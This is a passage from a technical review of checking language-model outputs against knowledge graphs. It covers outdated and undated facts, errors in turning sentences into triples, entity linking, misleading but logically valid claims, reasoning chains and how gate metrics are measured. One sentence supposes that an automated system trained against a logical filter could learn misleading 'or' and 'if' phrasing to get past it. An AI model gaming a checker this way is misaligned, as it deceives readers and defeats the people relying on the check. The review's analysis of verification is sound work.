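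The figures also fit the expectation that more accurate models gain less from automatic correction. With the smaller model, Data Commons corrected about 20 wrong values for every right one it would have replaced with a wrong one. With the larger model, the ratio was about seven to one. The comparison is rough because the two models produced different statistics.

Coverage was the greater problem. Only 23 to 24 percent of the questions the models wrote got any response from Data Commons, mainly because it lacked the data. A strict gate that blocked every statistic the graph couldn't confirm would have withheld most of them.

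A second method fetched tables from Data Commons and gave them to a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to write the answer. About 99 percent of the numbers it quoted matched the tables, but it drew wrong conclusions from them in 6 to 20 percent of cases. Only 24 to 29 percent of its answers used the tables at all. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the test was small and that their own team did most of the judging.

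Google has since made the data available to other systems. *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* (Shah, 2025) announced a server that lets AI agents query Data Commons through a common standard for connecting models to tools. An organization can point the server at its own instance instead of the public one (Data Commons, 2025). In December 2025, an extension brought the same data to Google's command-line assistant (Moscoe, Shah and Betts, *Announcing the Data Commons Gemini CLI extension*). A user can ask it to rank the rich countries of the OECD by GDP per person, a type of request that Data Commons gives as an example. These tools originally had to run on the user's own machine, but *Access public data insights faster* (Moscoe, 2026) announced a version hosted on Google Cloud.

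DataGemma's first method compared a number from the model's memory with one from the graph. With the newer tools, an agent queries Data Commons before answering and has only the graph's number. Without a second number to compare, a failed lookup can go unnoticed unless the builder adds a separate check. The 2024 error rates came from small models and an early interface, so they don't show how often the current tools fail.

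### What a live query doesn't fix

Querying a graph live avoids relying on an outdated copy, but the graph itself can still lag behind the world. Anyone can query Wikidata live, yet its entry for Roku was still wrong years after the company moved, so a live check would have blocked a model that correctly placed the company in San Jose. Hogan, Vrandečić and colleagues point out that graphs fed by live data on sports, markets or weather can be as up to date as any text. Elsewhere, editors have to find and verify a change before they enter it. Wikidata has tens of thousands of active editors, far fewer than the number of people who post about current events, so it can lag behind on obscure events.

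A stored copy adds its own delay. *SWORD*, published in September 2026, uses a copy of Wikidata from September 2024. That is reasonable for a benchmark that needs fixed answers, but a gate using such a copy would lack two years of events. Suppose a graph of company heads is 95 percent accurate when someone copies it, and a tenth of the companies change heads each year. After two years, the copy is only about 77 percent accurate. If the model is right 90 percent of the time and its errors don't coincide with the graph's, about 67 percent of the answers the gate rejects will be correct. If the model's training data are as old as the copy, the model will often name the same former head, and the gate will pass the outdated answer.

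Many facts hold only for a period, and a triple without dates doesn't show which. Suppose the graph contains either a single undated triple for Los Gatos, or two dated ones with Los Gatos until 2019 and San Jose since. If the ontology allows a company one headquarters at a time, a check gives these results:

| Claim | Undated triple | Dated triples |
|---|---|---|
| Roku has its headquarters in San Jose | Contradicted | Supported |
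| Roku has its headquarters in Los Gatos | Supported | Contradicted |
| Roku had its headquarters in Los Gatos in 2018 | Date ignored | Supported |

The undated triple gets both claims about the present wrong, and querying it live makes no difference.

An answer can also go out of date between the check and its use. A gate may approve the name of a company's chief executive in the morning, but the executive may resign before a program sends them a contract that afternoon. If an editor changes the graph while a gate is checking a long answer, the gate may test the first claim against the old version and the last against the new one, and approve a combination of claims that were never in the graph at the same time.

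Live graphs are sometimes unavailable, and the builder has to decide in advance what the gate should do then. It can withhold every answer, release answers unchecked, or check them against a stored copy. Using a stored copy is usually best, provided the answer carries the copy's date. In every case, the program must distinguish a failed query from an empty result. An empty result means that the graph doesn't contain the triple, while a failed query provides no evidence either way. A strict gate that treats failed queries as empty results will report every claim as unsupported during an outage.

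Finally, it may be impossible to repeat a check against a live graph. Andrade and colleagues had two lists of entities, one contained in the other, and fetched their triples from DBpedia at different times. The results for the shared entities didn't fully match because the graph had changed in between. This is a minor issue for a study, but it could be a serious problem for a hospital that has to explain why its system approved an answer last March.

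### Dates, sources and saved versions

Time stamps partly solve the problem of outdated facts. Each triple needs one for the period when the fact held and another for when the graph recorded it. The first lets a checker match a claim about 2018 with the facts of 2018. The second shows what the graph contained when the gate approved an answer. Editors can also mark an old triple as deprecated instead of deleting it, so that the checker can tell a former headquarters from an invented one. These measures don't help until someone enters the change, so a builder could also set a maximum age for each relation. For example, a chief executive recorded ten years ago should be checked again, while a birthplace of the same age is probably still correct.

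Provenance is the record of where a triple came from. It lets a checker count two triples copied from the same Wikipedia article as one piece of evidence. This reduces the risk from shared sources, but provenance can't show which sources the model learned from. When an editor finds that a source was wrong, they can use provenance to find every other triple taken from it. The record should also show who made each change, because an attacker who can write to the graph can make the gate approve falsehoods and block truths.

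An operator can make checks repeatable by saving dated snapshots of the graph, checking all the claims in an answer against the same snapshot, and storing the snapshot's identifier with the verdict. If a triple later turns out to be false, the operator can find the verdicts that relied on it.

A gate works best when it uses a recent snapshot for most relations and queries the live graph only for those that change quickly, saving each response with a timestamp. The saved responses matter most for fast-changing facts, because without them an auditor who repeats a query and gets a different result can't tell whether the gate made a mistake or the graph has changed. When the model and the graph disagree, it is better to check a second source before blocking the answer, unless an audit has shown that the graph is much more accurate than the model on that relation.

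## What is lost when sentences and reasoning become graph statements?

Most graph checks first use a language model to turn each sentence into triples or a logical formula. The comparison that follows may be exact, but its guarantee applies to the translation rather than the original sentence.

Suppose a model writes "The Giants did not win the World Series in 2014" and the translator drops the "not". The checker looks up the Giants' 2014 win, finds the triple and correctly reports that the win is supported. The gate then releases the false sentence with that triple as its evidence.

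### Nine mistranslations

The table shows common errors, most of them on the example graph:

| What is lost or changed | Sentence | What the checker looks up | Effect in a strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole claim | The Giants won in 2014 and again in 2016 | Giants won in 2014 | The false 2016 win goes unchecked |
| The right entity | Berlin is one of Germany's states | The city of Berlin is a state | Blocks a true claim |
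| The direction | The Giants are Lou Seal's mascot | Lou Seal is the Giants' mascot | Passes a false claim |
| The exact relation | The Giants played in the 2002 World Series | Giants won in 2002 | Blocks a true claim |
| A date or condition | The drug is safe for adults under 65 | The drug is safe for adults | Blocks a claim that may be true |
| Negation | The Giants did not win in 2014 | Giants won in 2014 | Passes a false claim |
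| Quantity | The Giants won every year from 2010 to 2014 | Giants won in 2010, 2012 and 2014 | Passes a false claim |
| Possibility | The Giants may win in 2027 | Giants won in 2027 | Blocks a reasonable forecast |
| Cause | The Giants won in 2014 because of their mascot | Giants won in 2014; Lou Seal is their mascot | Passes an unfounded claim |

Five of the nine losses let a false or unfounded statement through a strict gate, even if the graph is perfect. The other four block statements that may well be true.

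The Berlin example comes from *Contextual Augmentation for Entity Linking using Large Language Models* (2025), which points out that the city and the state share a label but are separate entities. A wrong link can also make a claim look better supported than it is. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a case in which a sentence calls a man named Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. An extractor shortens this to "Miller has been described as an architect", and a search finds a page that seems to support the claim but is about a different Miller, who designs buildings.

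Near-miss relations are hard to avoid because a graph has a fixed list of relations and a language has many more verbs. *Wikontic* (2025) describes a system that fetches Wikidata relations similar to the one in the text and has a language model choose the best match. This prevents invented relation names, but if the graph has no relation for "played in", the model may choose "won".

The format itself loses some meaning, even when the translator makes no mistakes. A plain triple has no place for "may", "because" or "not". *Three Types of Negation of Triple and its Elements* (2026) argues that one kind of "not" would not be enough, and distinguishes contradictory, opposite and intermediary negation. For "the patient is young", these might be "not young", "old" and "middle-aged". The paper proposes an extended triple for all three, but a checker could use it only if the graph also stored these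 negations.

### How the errors compound

Suppose the extractor captures 90 percent of claims correctly, the system links the names correctly in 95 percent of them, and it finds the right relation in 90 percent. If the errors are independent, the share of claims that come through all three steps intact is

$$0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \approx 0.77$$

So nearly a quarter of claims are translated incorrectly, even though each step fails no more than one time in ten. An answer with three claims has about a 46 percent chance of having all three translated correctly.

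Assuming that the failures are independent can only slightly overstate how many claims survive, because it gives a result close to the worst case. In the worst case, every failure falls on a different claim and 75 percent survive. If the failures fall on the same difficult sentences, as many as 90 percent could survive.

A mistranslated true claim usually becomes a triple that the graph doesn't contain, so a strict gate could block up to 23 percent of true claims even if the graph were complete and accurate. A contradiction check would release most mistranslated claims, whether true or false, because the resulting triples rarely conflict with anything in the graph.

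*LLM-based Zero-shot Triple Extraction for Automated Ontology Generation from Software Engineering Standards* (2025) found that errors also compound within a single triple. Its systems scored lower on whole triples than on separate nodes, because an error in the subject, relation or object makes the whole triple wrong. One response is to use fewer steps. *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026) compared a pipeline that first finds entities and then classifies their relations with a model that writes complete triples at once. The single-step model did better, probably because it had no earlier stage to pass on errors, but the improvement was small, so merging steps doesn't remove the problem.

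### How often each step fails

Metropolitansky and Larson, at Microsoft Research, tested the first step, claim extraction, on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. They compared their own extractor, Claimify, with three others. They measured what share of the extracted claims follow from the original text, and what share of the text's checkable details the claims cover. For example, if an answer says that the American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes, a claim that it has "numerous" stars and stripes misses both numbers.

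| Extractor | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details covered |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

Language models seldom distort the claims they extract from a text, but they leave many out. Almost all the claims VeriScore extracted were faithful to the text, but it missed 44 percent of the details that a checker should have tested. A gate built on VeriScore could therefore approve every extracted claim and still release an answer with many unchecked statements.

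Metropolitansky and Larson also tested whether extracted claims had lost needed context. In their example, John Smith supports government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extractor keeps only "John Smith supports government regulations". A search may then find evidence that he opposes healthcare regulation, which would appear to refute the claim. For each extracted claim, they wrote a version with as much context as possible, searched the web for evidence on both versions, and compared the verdicts. The verdicts differed for 11 to 14 percent of claims, depending on the extractor and search engine. Some of those differences may come from the search results rather than the missing context, because each version had its own search.

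Claimify also drops any sentence it classifies as too ambiguous to interpret. For example, a reader can't tell from "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" whether AI advanced both fields at both companies. Dropping such a sentence is better than guessing its meaning, provided the gate marks it as unchecked. If the gate counts only failed claims, ambiguous sentences will pass without being checked.

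GPT-4o extracted the claims and did most of the judging in these tests. The researchers labelled 80 claims themselves and disagreed with GPT-4o on only five about whether the claim followed from the text, so the figures are probably about right for that model.

The claims in that study were still sentences. *KGCQual* (Misra, Udandarao and colleagues, 2026) scores triples by how far they depart from an ideal graph of the source sentence, where 0 is a perfect match. On two of its three test sets, language models scored between 0.28 and 0.33, while triples written by people scored 0.14 and 0.16. On the third, the best language model scored 0.24 and people scored 0.25. Software builds the ideal graph from the sentence's grammar, so a low score means that the triples keep the sentence's nouns and verbs, not that they would match a particular knowledge graph. ClausIE, an older extractor, packed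 four measurements of one asteroid into a single triple, which would match nothing in a graph that stores them separately. The paper also cites a finding that extraction systems get negation wrong in up to 40 percent of cases.

*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a research assistant that builds a graph as it reads. Only 2.4 percent of its 6,014 extracted triples had problems. Most of those were loosely related to the evidence, while 0.27 percent of all triples distorted the meaning or direction of a relation. In one case, the model wrote that misrepresentation in the media worsens legal barriers for transgender people, when the source gave the barriers as the cause. The low total is compatible with the figures above because it excludes omissions, and because this system could word its relations freely instead of fitting them to an existing graph.

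Entity linking fails more often than the 5 percent assumed in the calculation, at least on hard tests. *Select, Don't Train* (Polat, Daza and colleagues, 2026) used a search program to fetch 16 candidates for each name and had a language model choose among them. On ZELDA, a collection of tests from news, web pages and social media, the method reached an F1 of 86.3 with simple keyword search and 88.5 with a trained search model. The best earlier score was 82.3. ZELDA includes names chosen because a more famous entity shares them, so ordinary text may be easier. But most triples have two names to link, and if each link is independently right 88.5 percent of the time, both are right only 78 percent of the time.

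A linker that must pick a candidate will always be wrong when the right entity isn't among them. Polat and colleagues let the model answer "None of the candidates", and the keyword version scored 90.7 under a rule that rewards correct refusals. That score isn't comparable with 86.3, which was calculated by treating every refusal as an error. A gate should still prefer a refusal to a wrong link, because an unlinked claim can be sent to a person or a second source, whereas a wrongly linked claim is checked against facts about the wrong entity.

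Some recorded errors are faults in the tests. *It's All About the Confidence* (2026) examined 100 supposed linking errors in historical texts and found that in 41 the system had chosen the right entity or a related one. Wikidata, for instance, has separate entries for Apollo and Phoebus, two names for the same Greek god. Such mismatches would still affect a gate, because the fact it needs may be stored under the other entry. *Harnessing Deep LLM Participation for Robust Entity Linking* (2025) describes further cases in which the system picked an entity broader or narrower than the one in the text. Overly long explanations by the language model tended to cause these mismatches.

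### When the disagreement is about a word

A model and a graph can disagree even if they have the same facts and the translation is as good as the vocabulary allows. The Giants won the World Series in 1954, when they played in New York. If a model's output includes that win and the graph lists only titles won since the club moved to San Francisco, the mismatch is over what counts as "the Giants", and editing the list of wins wouldn't resolve it.

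Allen and Groth (2025), in *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*, call this a metalinguistic disagreement, which is a disagreement about how words are used. To test for it between language models and graphs, they took 250 Wikidata triples from T-REx, each matched to a Wikipedia abstract. They had nine language models classify each triple as true or not, given the abstract, and generate reasons. They then used GPT-4o to classify whether the reasons for each rejection showed a dispute about meaning.

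The nine models rejected between 10 and 50 percent of the triples, with an average of 25 percent. Disputes about meaning accounted for 4 to 26 percent of all triples, with an average of 10 percent, or about two in five rejections. One model rejected the triple "chocolate, made from material, sugar" because the abstract describes sugar as a sweetener added to chocolate. The model applied "made from" only to the main ingredient, while Wikidata uses it more broadly.

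Another of their examples is less convincing. The same model rejected "James II of England, followed by, Mary II" on the grounds that Mary replaced James and therefore didn't follow him directly. That could equally be a dispute about "followed by" or bad reasoning. Allen and Groth acknowledge that their method may confuse the two, that no people checked GPT-4o's judgments, and that 250 triples is a small sample. *FactNet* (2026) reports that T-REx's program sometimes matches a triple to the wrong sentence when several entities appear together, so some triples may have come with an abstract that didn't support them. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest, GPT-4o, had the fewest disputes about meaning. Such disputes probably occur, but the experiment's rate of two in five is too uncertain to use in designing a gate.

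Allen and Groth propose a better benchmark. People would read a summary and a statement made from a triple, then mark whether they disagree with the facts or with the meaning of a term. The benchmark would draw on several graphs and include ambiguous words, facts that change over time, words of degree such as "tall", and cases with no dispute about meaning. Allen and Groth have published only a first version.

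Factual errors and disagreements over what a relation means need different repairs. An editor can correct a wrong triple, but if the dispute is over what "made from" means, someone has to define the relation more precisely or put the graph's definition in the model's prompt. A builder could start with the relations that produce the most conflicts and read a few dozen of those conflicts. If most are about what a word means, editing individual facts won't help.

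### Sound conclusions that mislead

A claim can be translated perfectly into logic, pass the check, and still leave a reader with a false belief. *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which a store holds one verified fact, that tariffs for France will go up 10 percent. A checker receives the claim that tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10 percent. In logic, an "or" statement is true if either part is true, so the claim follows from the fact and the checker passes it. But people who hear "A or B" generally take both to be possible, so a reader would conclude that other countries may face higher tariffs, which nothing in the store supports.

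They give four more statements that follow from the same fact:

| Statement the checker passes | What a reader is likely to infer |
|---|---|
| Tariffs for France will rise 10%, and tariffs for France will rise 10% | There will be two rises |
| If interest rates don't fall, tariffs for France will rise 10% | If interest rates fall, they won't |
| If tariffs for France don't rise, French goods will flood the market | If they do rise, the goods won't |
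| Tariffs for France may rise 10% | They may not |

The two "if" statements pass because, in classical logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false or Q is true, even when P and Q are unrelated.

As a remedy, Chan and colleagues propose "claim expansion". A language model lists what readers would probably infer from a claim, the logical checker tests each inference, and the claim's score is the share that pass. The "France or other countries" claim would lose points because the store doesn't support the inference about other countries. The system could ignore or discount inferences the language model isn't confident about. Chan and colleagues add that developers shouldn't train this model to follow strict logic, because it would then get worse at predicting what people infer. A builder could avoid this problem by using one model for reasoning and another for predicting readers' inferences.

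They answer three objections:

- *Add a second test to the logical one.* If a claim has to pass both, the checker will reject reasonable inferences that aren't logically valid, such as concluding from "the central bank may raise rates" that it may not. If passing either is enough, the misleading claims still get through.
- *People who spread falsehoods don't bother with "or" and "if".* People may not, but an automated system trained to get past a logical filter could learn to.
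- *Show users the derivation and let them decide.* Many users won't read it or won't notice the problem, and if they ask a language model to read it for them, the check depends on a model again.

The argument is right that logical support and honest communication are different things, but its remedy, claim expansion, is untested. Claim expansion also uses the logical checker to test inferences, so it penalizes the reasonable inferences that the reply to the first objection is meant to protect. An accurate report that the central bank may raise rates would lose points because the inference "it may not" doesn't follow logically.

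The tariff examples mainly concern systems that translate text into logical formulas. A checker that looks up single triples can't pass an "or" or "if" statement as such, because triples can't express one. But simple true statements can mislead too. In another example from Chan and colleagues, "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her" suggests that the fight came first and contributed to the decision. A checker that splits the sentence into two claims will confirm both, even if John had decided before the fight.

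Claim expansion could work well with a graph in cases like the quiz question. Asked when Lou Seal's team last won, a model might reply, "The Giants won the World Series in 2010." The graph supports that statement, but a reader would infer that the Giants haven't won since, which the triples for 2012 and 2014 refute.

### True steps that lead to a wrong answer

A chain of reasoning can fail even if every triple in it is true. For example, one path through Freebase for finding Justin Bieber's brother goes from Justin to his father, Jeremy Bieber, by the relation "child of", and from Jeremy to Jaxon Bieber by "father of". Jaxon is the right answer, but Jeremy is also Justin's father, so the same two relations lead back to Justin. A checker that accepts any connected path of true triples would accept that Justin is his own brother.

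Errors of this kind are common in systems that search for paths. *S-Path-RAG* (2026) attributes 28 percent of its system's errors to chains that were plausible in meaning but incorrect.

A full check of a chain must therefore confirm that each triple is in the graph, that each step starts where the last one ended, and that the relations together express the question. A program can check the first two, much as CPUNeSy checks a derivation edge by edge. The third requires interpreting the question, which brings back the language model and its errors.

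Some work assumes the third part away. *FaithRL* (2026), which trains models to reason from evidence, assumes that a model that uses only verified evidence never answers wrongly, and that one that uses all the necessary evidence always answers correctly. It acknowledges that both assumptions are idealizations. The Bieber path is a counterexample to the first. On the second, *Reliable Reasoning Path* (2025) notes that a model can answer wrongly even with the correct path in its prompt, for instance because the prompt also contains many redundant paths.

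### Right answers by wrong paths

A check of the final answer alone would miss the opposite failure, a right answer reached by a wrong path. To measure how often this happens, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, had models answer questions that need two or more steps and write out their reasoning in a fixed format. A program then did the following:

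1. It matched each written step to the most similar triple in Freebase.
2. It marked a factual error if any match scored below 0.7.
3. It checked that each triple began where the previous one ended.
4. It checked that the path ended at a correct answer.

The table gives F1 scores for the answers and for the reasoning on two sets of questions, for four of the six models:

| Model | CWQ, answers | CWQ, reasoning | GrailQA, answers | GrailQA, reasoning |
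|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 49.9 | 37.1 | 23.7 | 4.2 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 49.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 2.9 |
| Vicuna, 33B | 44.5 | 15.9 | 18.3 | 1.0 |
| Mistral, 7B | 36.5 | 25.2 | 16.4 | 2.1 |

On average across all six, the reasoning scored 15.8 points below the answers on CWQ and 16.4 points below on GrailQA. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models often reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning.

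Part of the gap comes from the method. The program treats Freebase as complete, so it counts a true step that Freebase lacks as a factual error. It also marked as faulty about one in six of the chains that two human experts judged sound, in a comparison on 100 of ChatGPT's CWQ answers. A rough correction for the program's errors would raise ChatGPT's reasoning score on CWQ from 37 to about 42 and narrow the gap from 13 points to 8. Nobody made the same comparison on GrailQA, where the very low reasoning scores, from 1 to 4, suggest that the matching often failed.

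The program can also be too lenient. The score for each match is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1: how similar the sentence is to the triple, and how well each of the triple's two names matches the sentence. If both names match perfectly, a similarity of 0.1 is enough to reach 0.7. The step "the Giants are Lou Seal's mascot" would therefore match the correct triple easily. The program builds the path from the triple, not the sentence, so the path doesn't show that the sentence reversed the relation.

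Nguyen and colleagues also report that the gap grows with model size. Their GrailQA results mostly fit this pattern, but on CWQ, ChatGPT had a smaller gap than a 7-billion-parameter model. All of these models date from 2023, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. The results are still good evidence that answer scores overstate the quality of the written reasoning.

In a separate test, the models judged ready-made paths, some of which contained deliberate errors. Without examples in the prompt, they were right 75 to 93 percent of the time on CWQ. They did worst on paths whose triples were all true but in the wrong order. A language model that judges chains for a soft check may have the same weakness, so it makes sense to have a program check the order.

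### What a checked chain shows about the model

A chain that passes every check doesn't show how the model reached its answer. Li and Song describe the written chain as a sequence of claims that a system displays, not a view into the model's hidden computation. The model may have learned in training that the answer to the Lou Seal question is 2014, and written the steps about the mascot and the team only because the prompt asked for reasoning. The check correctly confirms these steps, but they may not have influenced the answer.

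Luo and colleagues' results on CWQ fit this explanation, since removing the graph constraint made many paths false but hardly changed the hit rate. If the answers had depended on the paths, the hit rate should have fallen. A more direct test would change one step, such as the name of the team, and have the model continue from there. If it still answers 2014, the chain didn't produce the answer.

An answer's source is easier to identify when the system's design determines it. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) sorts answers into three groups. In the first, a program runs a query on the graph and its result is the answer. In the second, the graph supplies candidates and the language model chooses among them, partly from memory. In the third, the model answers from memory alone. The paper gives each group a weight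 and averages the weights into a "Knowledge Grounded Rate". For an answer in the first group, the saved query did produce the answer, although a model may have written the query and misread the question.

How the model actually reached its answer may not matter to someone who needs only that answer. If the stated steps are true and the conclusion follows from them, the argument is good however the model arrived at it. But the model's actual process matters to a developer who wants to predict how it will do on other questions. A thousand checked reasoning chains about well-covered subjects don't show that the model can reason its way to an answer when the graph has no relevant facts and what the model remembers is wrong.

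## How these checks are tested and what the scores show

Most papers on graph checks report a single accuracy or F1 score, usually from a test in which about half the claims are false. Builders can use that score to rank systems on the same test, but they can't work out from it how many true claims a gate would block in use, or how many false ones would still reach users.

### What to measure

A test should report the two kinds of mistake separately, along with how much the gate leaves undecided and what each check costs:

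| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| False rejection rate | True claims blocked, divided by all true claims |
| False acceptance rate | False claims released, divided by all false claims |
| Share judged | Claims that get a verdict, divided by all claims |
| Error among released claims | False claims released, divided by all claims released |
| Delay | Waiting time for a single request, both typical and worst |
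| Cost | Model calls, searches and money per claim |

Accuracy can stay almost constant while the two error rates change greatly. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. This benchmark uses Wikidata to measure how often language models make things up. A program picks a random entity and asks the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts. To check that the model has described the right entity, a filter scores the reply's similarity to the entity's Wikipedia description and rejects the reply if the score falls below a threshold.

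People judged 495 of the same cases by hand. The published precision, recall and agreement figures are enough to work out both error rates at each threshold:

| Threshold | Good replies rejected | Bad replies passed | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 27% | 17% | 79.19% |
| 0.725 | 15% | 25% | 78.99% |
| 0.700 | 5% | 34% | 77.98% |

From the first row to the last, false rejections fall by four-fifths and false acceptances double, but agreement changes by about one point. Robertson and colleagues favor the lowest threshold because a bad reply that passes still gets fact-checked, while a good reply that fails gets no points. A gate with no second stage might need a high threshold instead.

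The fact check turns each Wikidata triple into a sentence and uses a small classifier to test whether the reply implies it. If the classifier finds no implication, a language model checks the reply, and in the rare cases where the two directly conflict, another language model chooses between them. This procedure agreed with people 87.74 percent of the time, compared with 79.18 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo acting as the judge. The people judged only whether the reply stated the fact, so the figure measures how well the program detects stated facts, and Wikidata could be wrong without lowering it. The program also counts a requested fact as incorrect if the reply leaves it out, so the benchmark's "hallucination rate" includes some omissions.

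Published delays also need careful reading. The fact check in KGHaluBench averaged 1.49 seconds per fact. For SHARP, the agent that audits triples with graph and web tools, Ma and colleagues report 1.86 seconds per triple on their Freebase set, but they divided the total running time by the number of triples while 50 workers ran in parallel. If all 50 were busy throughout, each triple took about 93 seconds on average, which would be fine for an overnight audit but too slow for a chat assistant. Heo and colleagues count searches per triple, which doesn't depend on the hardware. On triples with rare relations, their trained AgentKGV reached a macro F1 of 0.871 with 1.63 searches, while IRCoT, an older method that alternates searching and reasoning, reached 0.834 with 5.39.

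### What abstaining does to a score

A system can lower its error rate by declining to answer. In KGHaluBench, two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each described the right entity in 38.8 percent of their replies. Llama's replies failed the first filter 30 percent of the time and Gemma's 59 percent, almost entirely because Llama declined 31 percent of the questions and Gemma fewer than 3 percent.

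The same effect can make a less useful model look better. Of the 25 models tested, GPT-5 Mini had the lowest failure rate on the first filter, at 7.7 percent of the replies in which it attempted an answer, compared with 8.2 percent for GPT-5. But GPT-5 Mini declined half of the questions, while GPT-5 declined a tenth. Out of 1,000 questions, GPT-5 Mini would produce about 465 replies that pass the filter and GPT-5 about 826.

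Scores also depend on how a benchmark treats abstentions. KGHaluBench gives one point out of three for declining a question, to reward models for declining when they lack the answer. A model that declined every question would score about 33 percent, and six of the 25 models scored lower. That can be reasonable, because a model that is wrong most of the time may well be worse than one that never answers. But the one-point value is a choice, and a different value would change the order of the models.

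Testers of a gate must likewise choose how to count the claims it sends to a person for review. If they leave those claims out, the gate can look accurate by judging only the easy ones. If they count them as blocked, a gate that sends 50 doubtful claims to an editor scores the same as one that deletes them. It is better to report these claims separately and state how many were true. Any systems being compared should then refer the same number of claims, so that neither gains by skipping more hard cases.

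### How common false claims are

Suppose a gate blocks 90 percent of false claims and 10 percent of true ones. On a test with 500 false and 500 true claims, it blocks 450 false claims and 50 true ones, so 90 percent of the claims it blocks are false.

If the same gate checks a model that gets only 5 percent of its claims wrong, 50 of every 1,000 claims are false. The gate blocks 45 of them, but it also blocks 95 of the 950 true claims, so only 32 percent of its 140 rejections are correct.

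If $\pi$ is the share of claims that are false, $s$ the share of false claims the gate catches, and $r$ its false rejection rate, the share of rejections that are right is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)r}$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $r = 0.1$:

| Claims that are false | Rejections that are right | Released claims that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
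| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |

The last column supports keeping the gate. When 5 percent of claims are false, the gate reduces the share of false claims among those that reach users from one in 20 to about one in 170, but it also withholds a tenth of the true claims.

Accuracy is a poor measure of the gate's usefulness. The gate decides correctly on 90 percent of claims in every row of the table. When 5 percent of claims are false, releasing every claim would be correct 95 percent of the time, so using the gate is less accurate than having no gate, even though it removes nine-tenths of the errors.

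A gate that withholds a reply whenever one claim fails will block accurate replies with several claims more often than it rejects single true claims. If it rejects 10 percent of true claims and its mistakes are independent, it will block 27 percent of replies that contain three true claims and 65 percent of those that contain ten. Anyone who plans to block whole replies should therefore measure error rates on whole replies.

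### FactKG and its claims

Much of the published evidence on checking claims against a graph comes from FactKG, the benchmark on which Pham and colleagues tested ClaimPKG. Its claims are in English and based on a 2015 version of DBpedia. Gautam and Pop (2024), in *FactGenius*, give the number of test claims in each of its five types, shown here with sentences based on the Giants graph:

| Type | Example | Test claims |
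|---|---|---|
| One-hop | The Giants won the World Series in 2014 | 1,914 |
| Conjunction | Lou Seal is the Giants' mascot, and the Giants won in 2014 | 3,069 |
| Existence | The Giants have a mascot | 870 |
| Multi-hop | Lou Seal's team won in 2014 | 1,874 |
| Negation | The Giants did not win in 2016 | 1,314 |

FactKG is useful for comparing how systems match a claim to triples, but three features make it easier than a gate's job. Each claim comes with a list of the DBpedia entities in it, so a system can skip entity linking. There are only two labels, supported and refuted, and 51 percent of the test claims are refuted. The labels also come from DBpedia, on the assumption that it is complete. One test claim, that the artist Keith Haring had a predecessor, is labelled "refuted" because DBpedia has no "predecessor" triple for him, though a person might reasonably count the artists who influenced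 him. A system can score well on such claims by matching the benchmark's reading of the graph, even if it can't tell true from false.

Systems can also do fairly well without seeing the graph. Gautam and Pop trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on only the claims and their labels, and it got 68 percent right. They take this as a sign that the model already holds relevant knowledge. That may be part of the reason, but the model could also have learned which wording tends to go with the label "refuted". The gain from a graph should therefore be measured from about 68 percent rather than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

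The choice of graph also affects the score. FactKG comes with a full copy of DBpedia and a reduced copy that contains only the relations its claims need. Gautam and Pop's best system got 87 percent right on the reduced copy and 84 percent on the full one. A version based on BERT, a similar model, fell from 82 to 76 percent. A company's graph will contain many irrelevant relations, so the scores on the full copy are a better guide to how a system would perform on it.

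### Three kinds of checker on the same claims

*Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization* (Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness, 2026) compared several types of checker on FactKG. Each checker received the same evidence, every triple within one step of the entities in the claim.

The symbolic checker calculates 29 numbers from each claim and its triples, such as how many triples there are, how many of the claim's entities appear in them, and how many separate pieces the graph has. XGBoost, a standard statistical method, learns from labelled examples which combinations of these numbers predict the label "supported". The graph neural network represents each entity as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates that list using the lists of neighboring entities. BERT receives the claim followed by the triples written out as text, and learns to output one of the two labels.

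| Checker | All claims | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic features with XGBoost | 66.5% | 41.1% |
| Graph neural network (QA-GNN) | 69.6% | 50.6% |
| BERT reading the triples as text | 92.7% | 91.7% |

Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that understanding the wording of the triples matters more than the structure of the graph. The result supports this for the systems in the table, but it provides little evidence about strict gates or contradiction checks. The symbolic checker predicts labels from the size and shape of the surrounding graph, without looking up whether the graph contains the claimed triple. Its 66.5 percent is close to the 68 percent that RoBERTa got from the claims alone. Because FactKG's labels come from the graph, a program that looked up each claim there would get nearly everything right if it translated the claims correctly. This experiment doesn't test that translation.

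BERT's score also depends on training with many labelled claims from the same benchmark, about 86,000 in this case. When Upadhyay and colleagues cut the training set to 9,645 claims, accuracy fell to 52.7 percent, barely better than guessing. They attribute the drop to BERT's 512-token limit, which cuts off part of the evidence in about half of the examples. With each training example limited to ten triples, accuracy rose to 73.5 percent when the triples were random, 77.5 percent when a program chose those that shared words with the claim, and 78.9 percent when GPT-4.1 mini helped to choose. Most of the improvement therefore came from shortening the inputs, and the language model's choices added just over one point.

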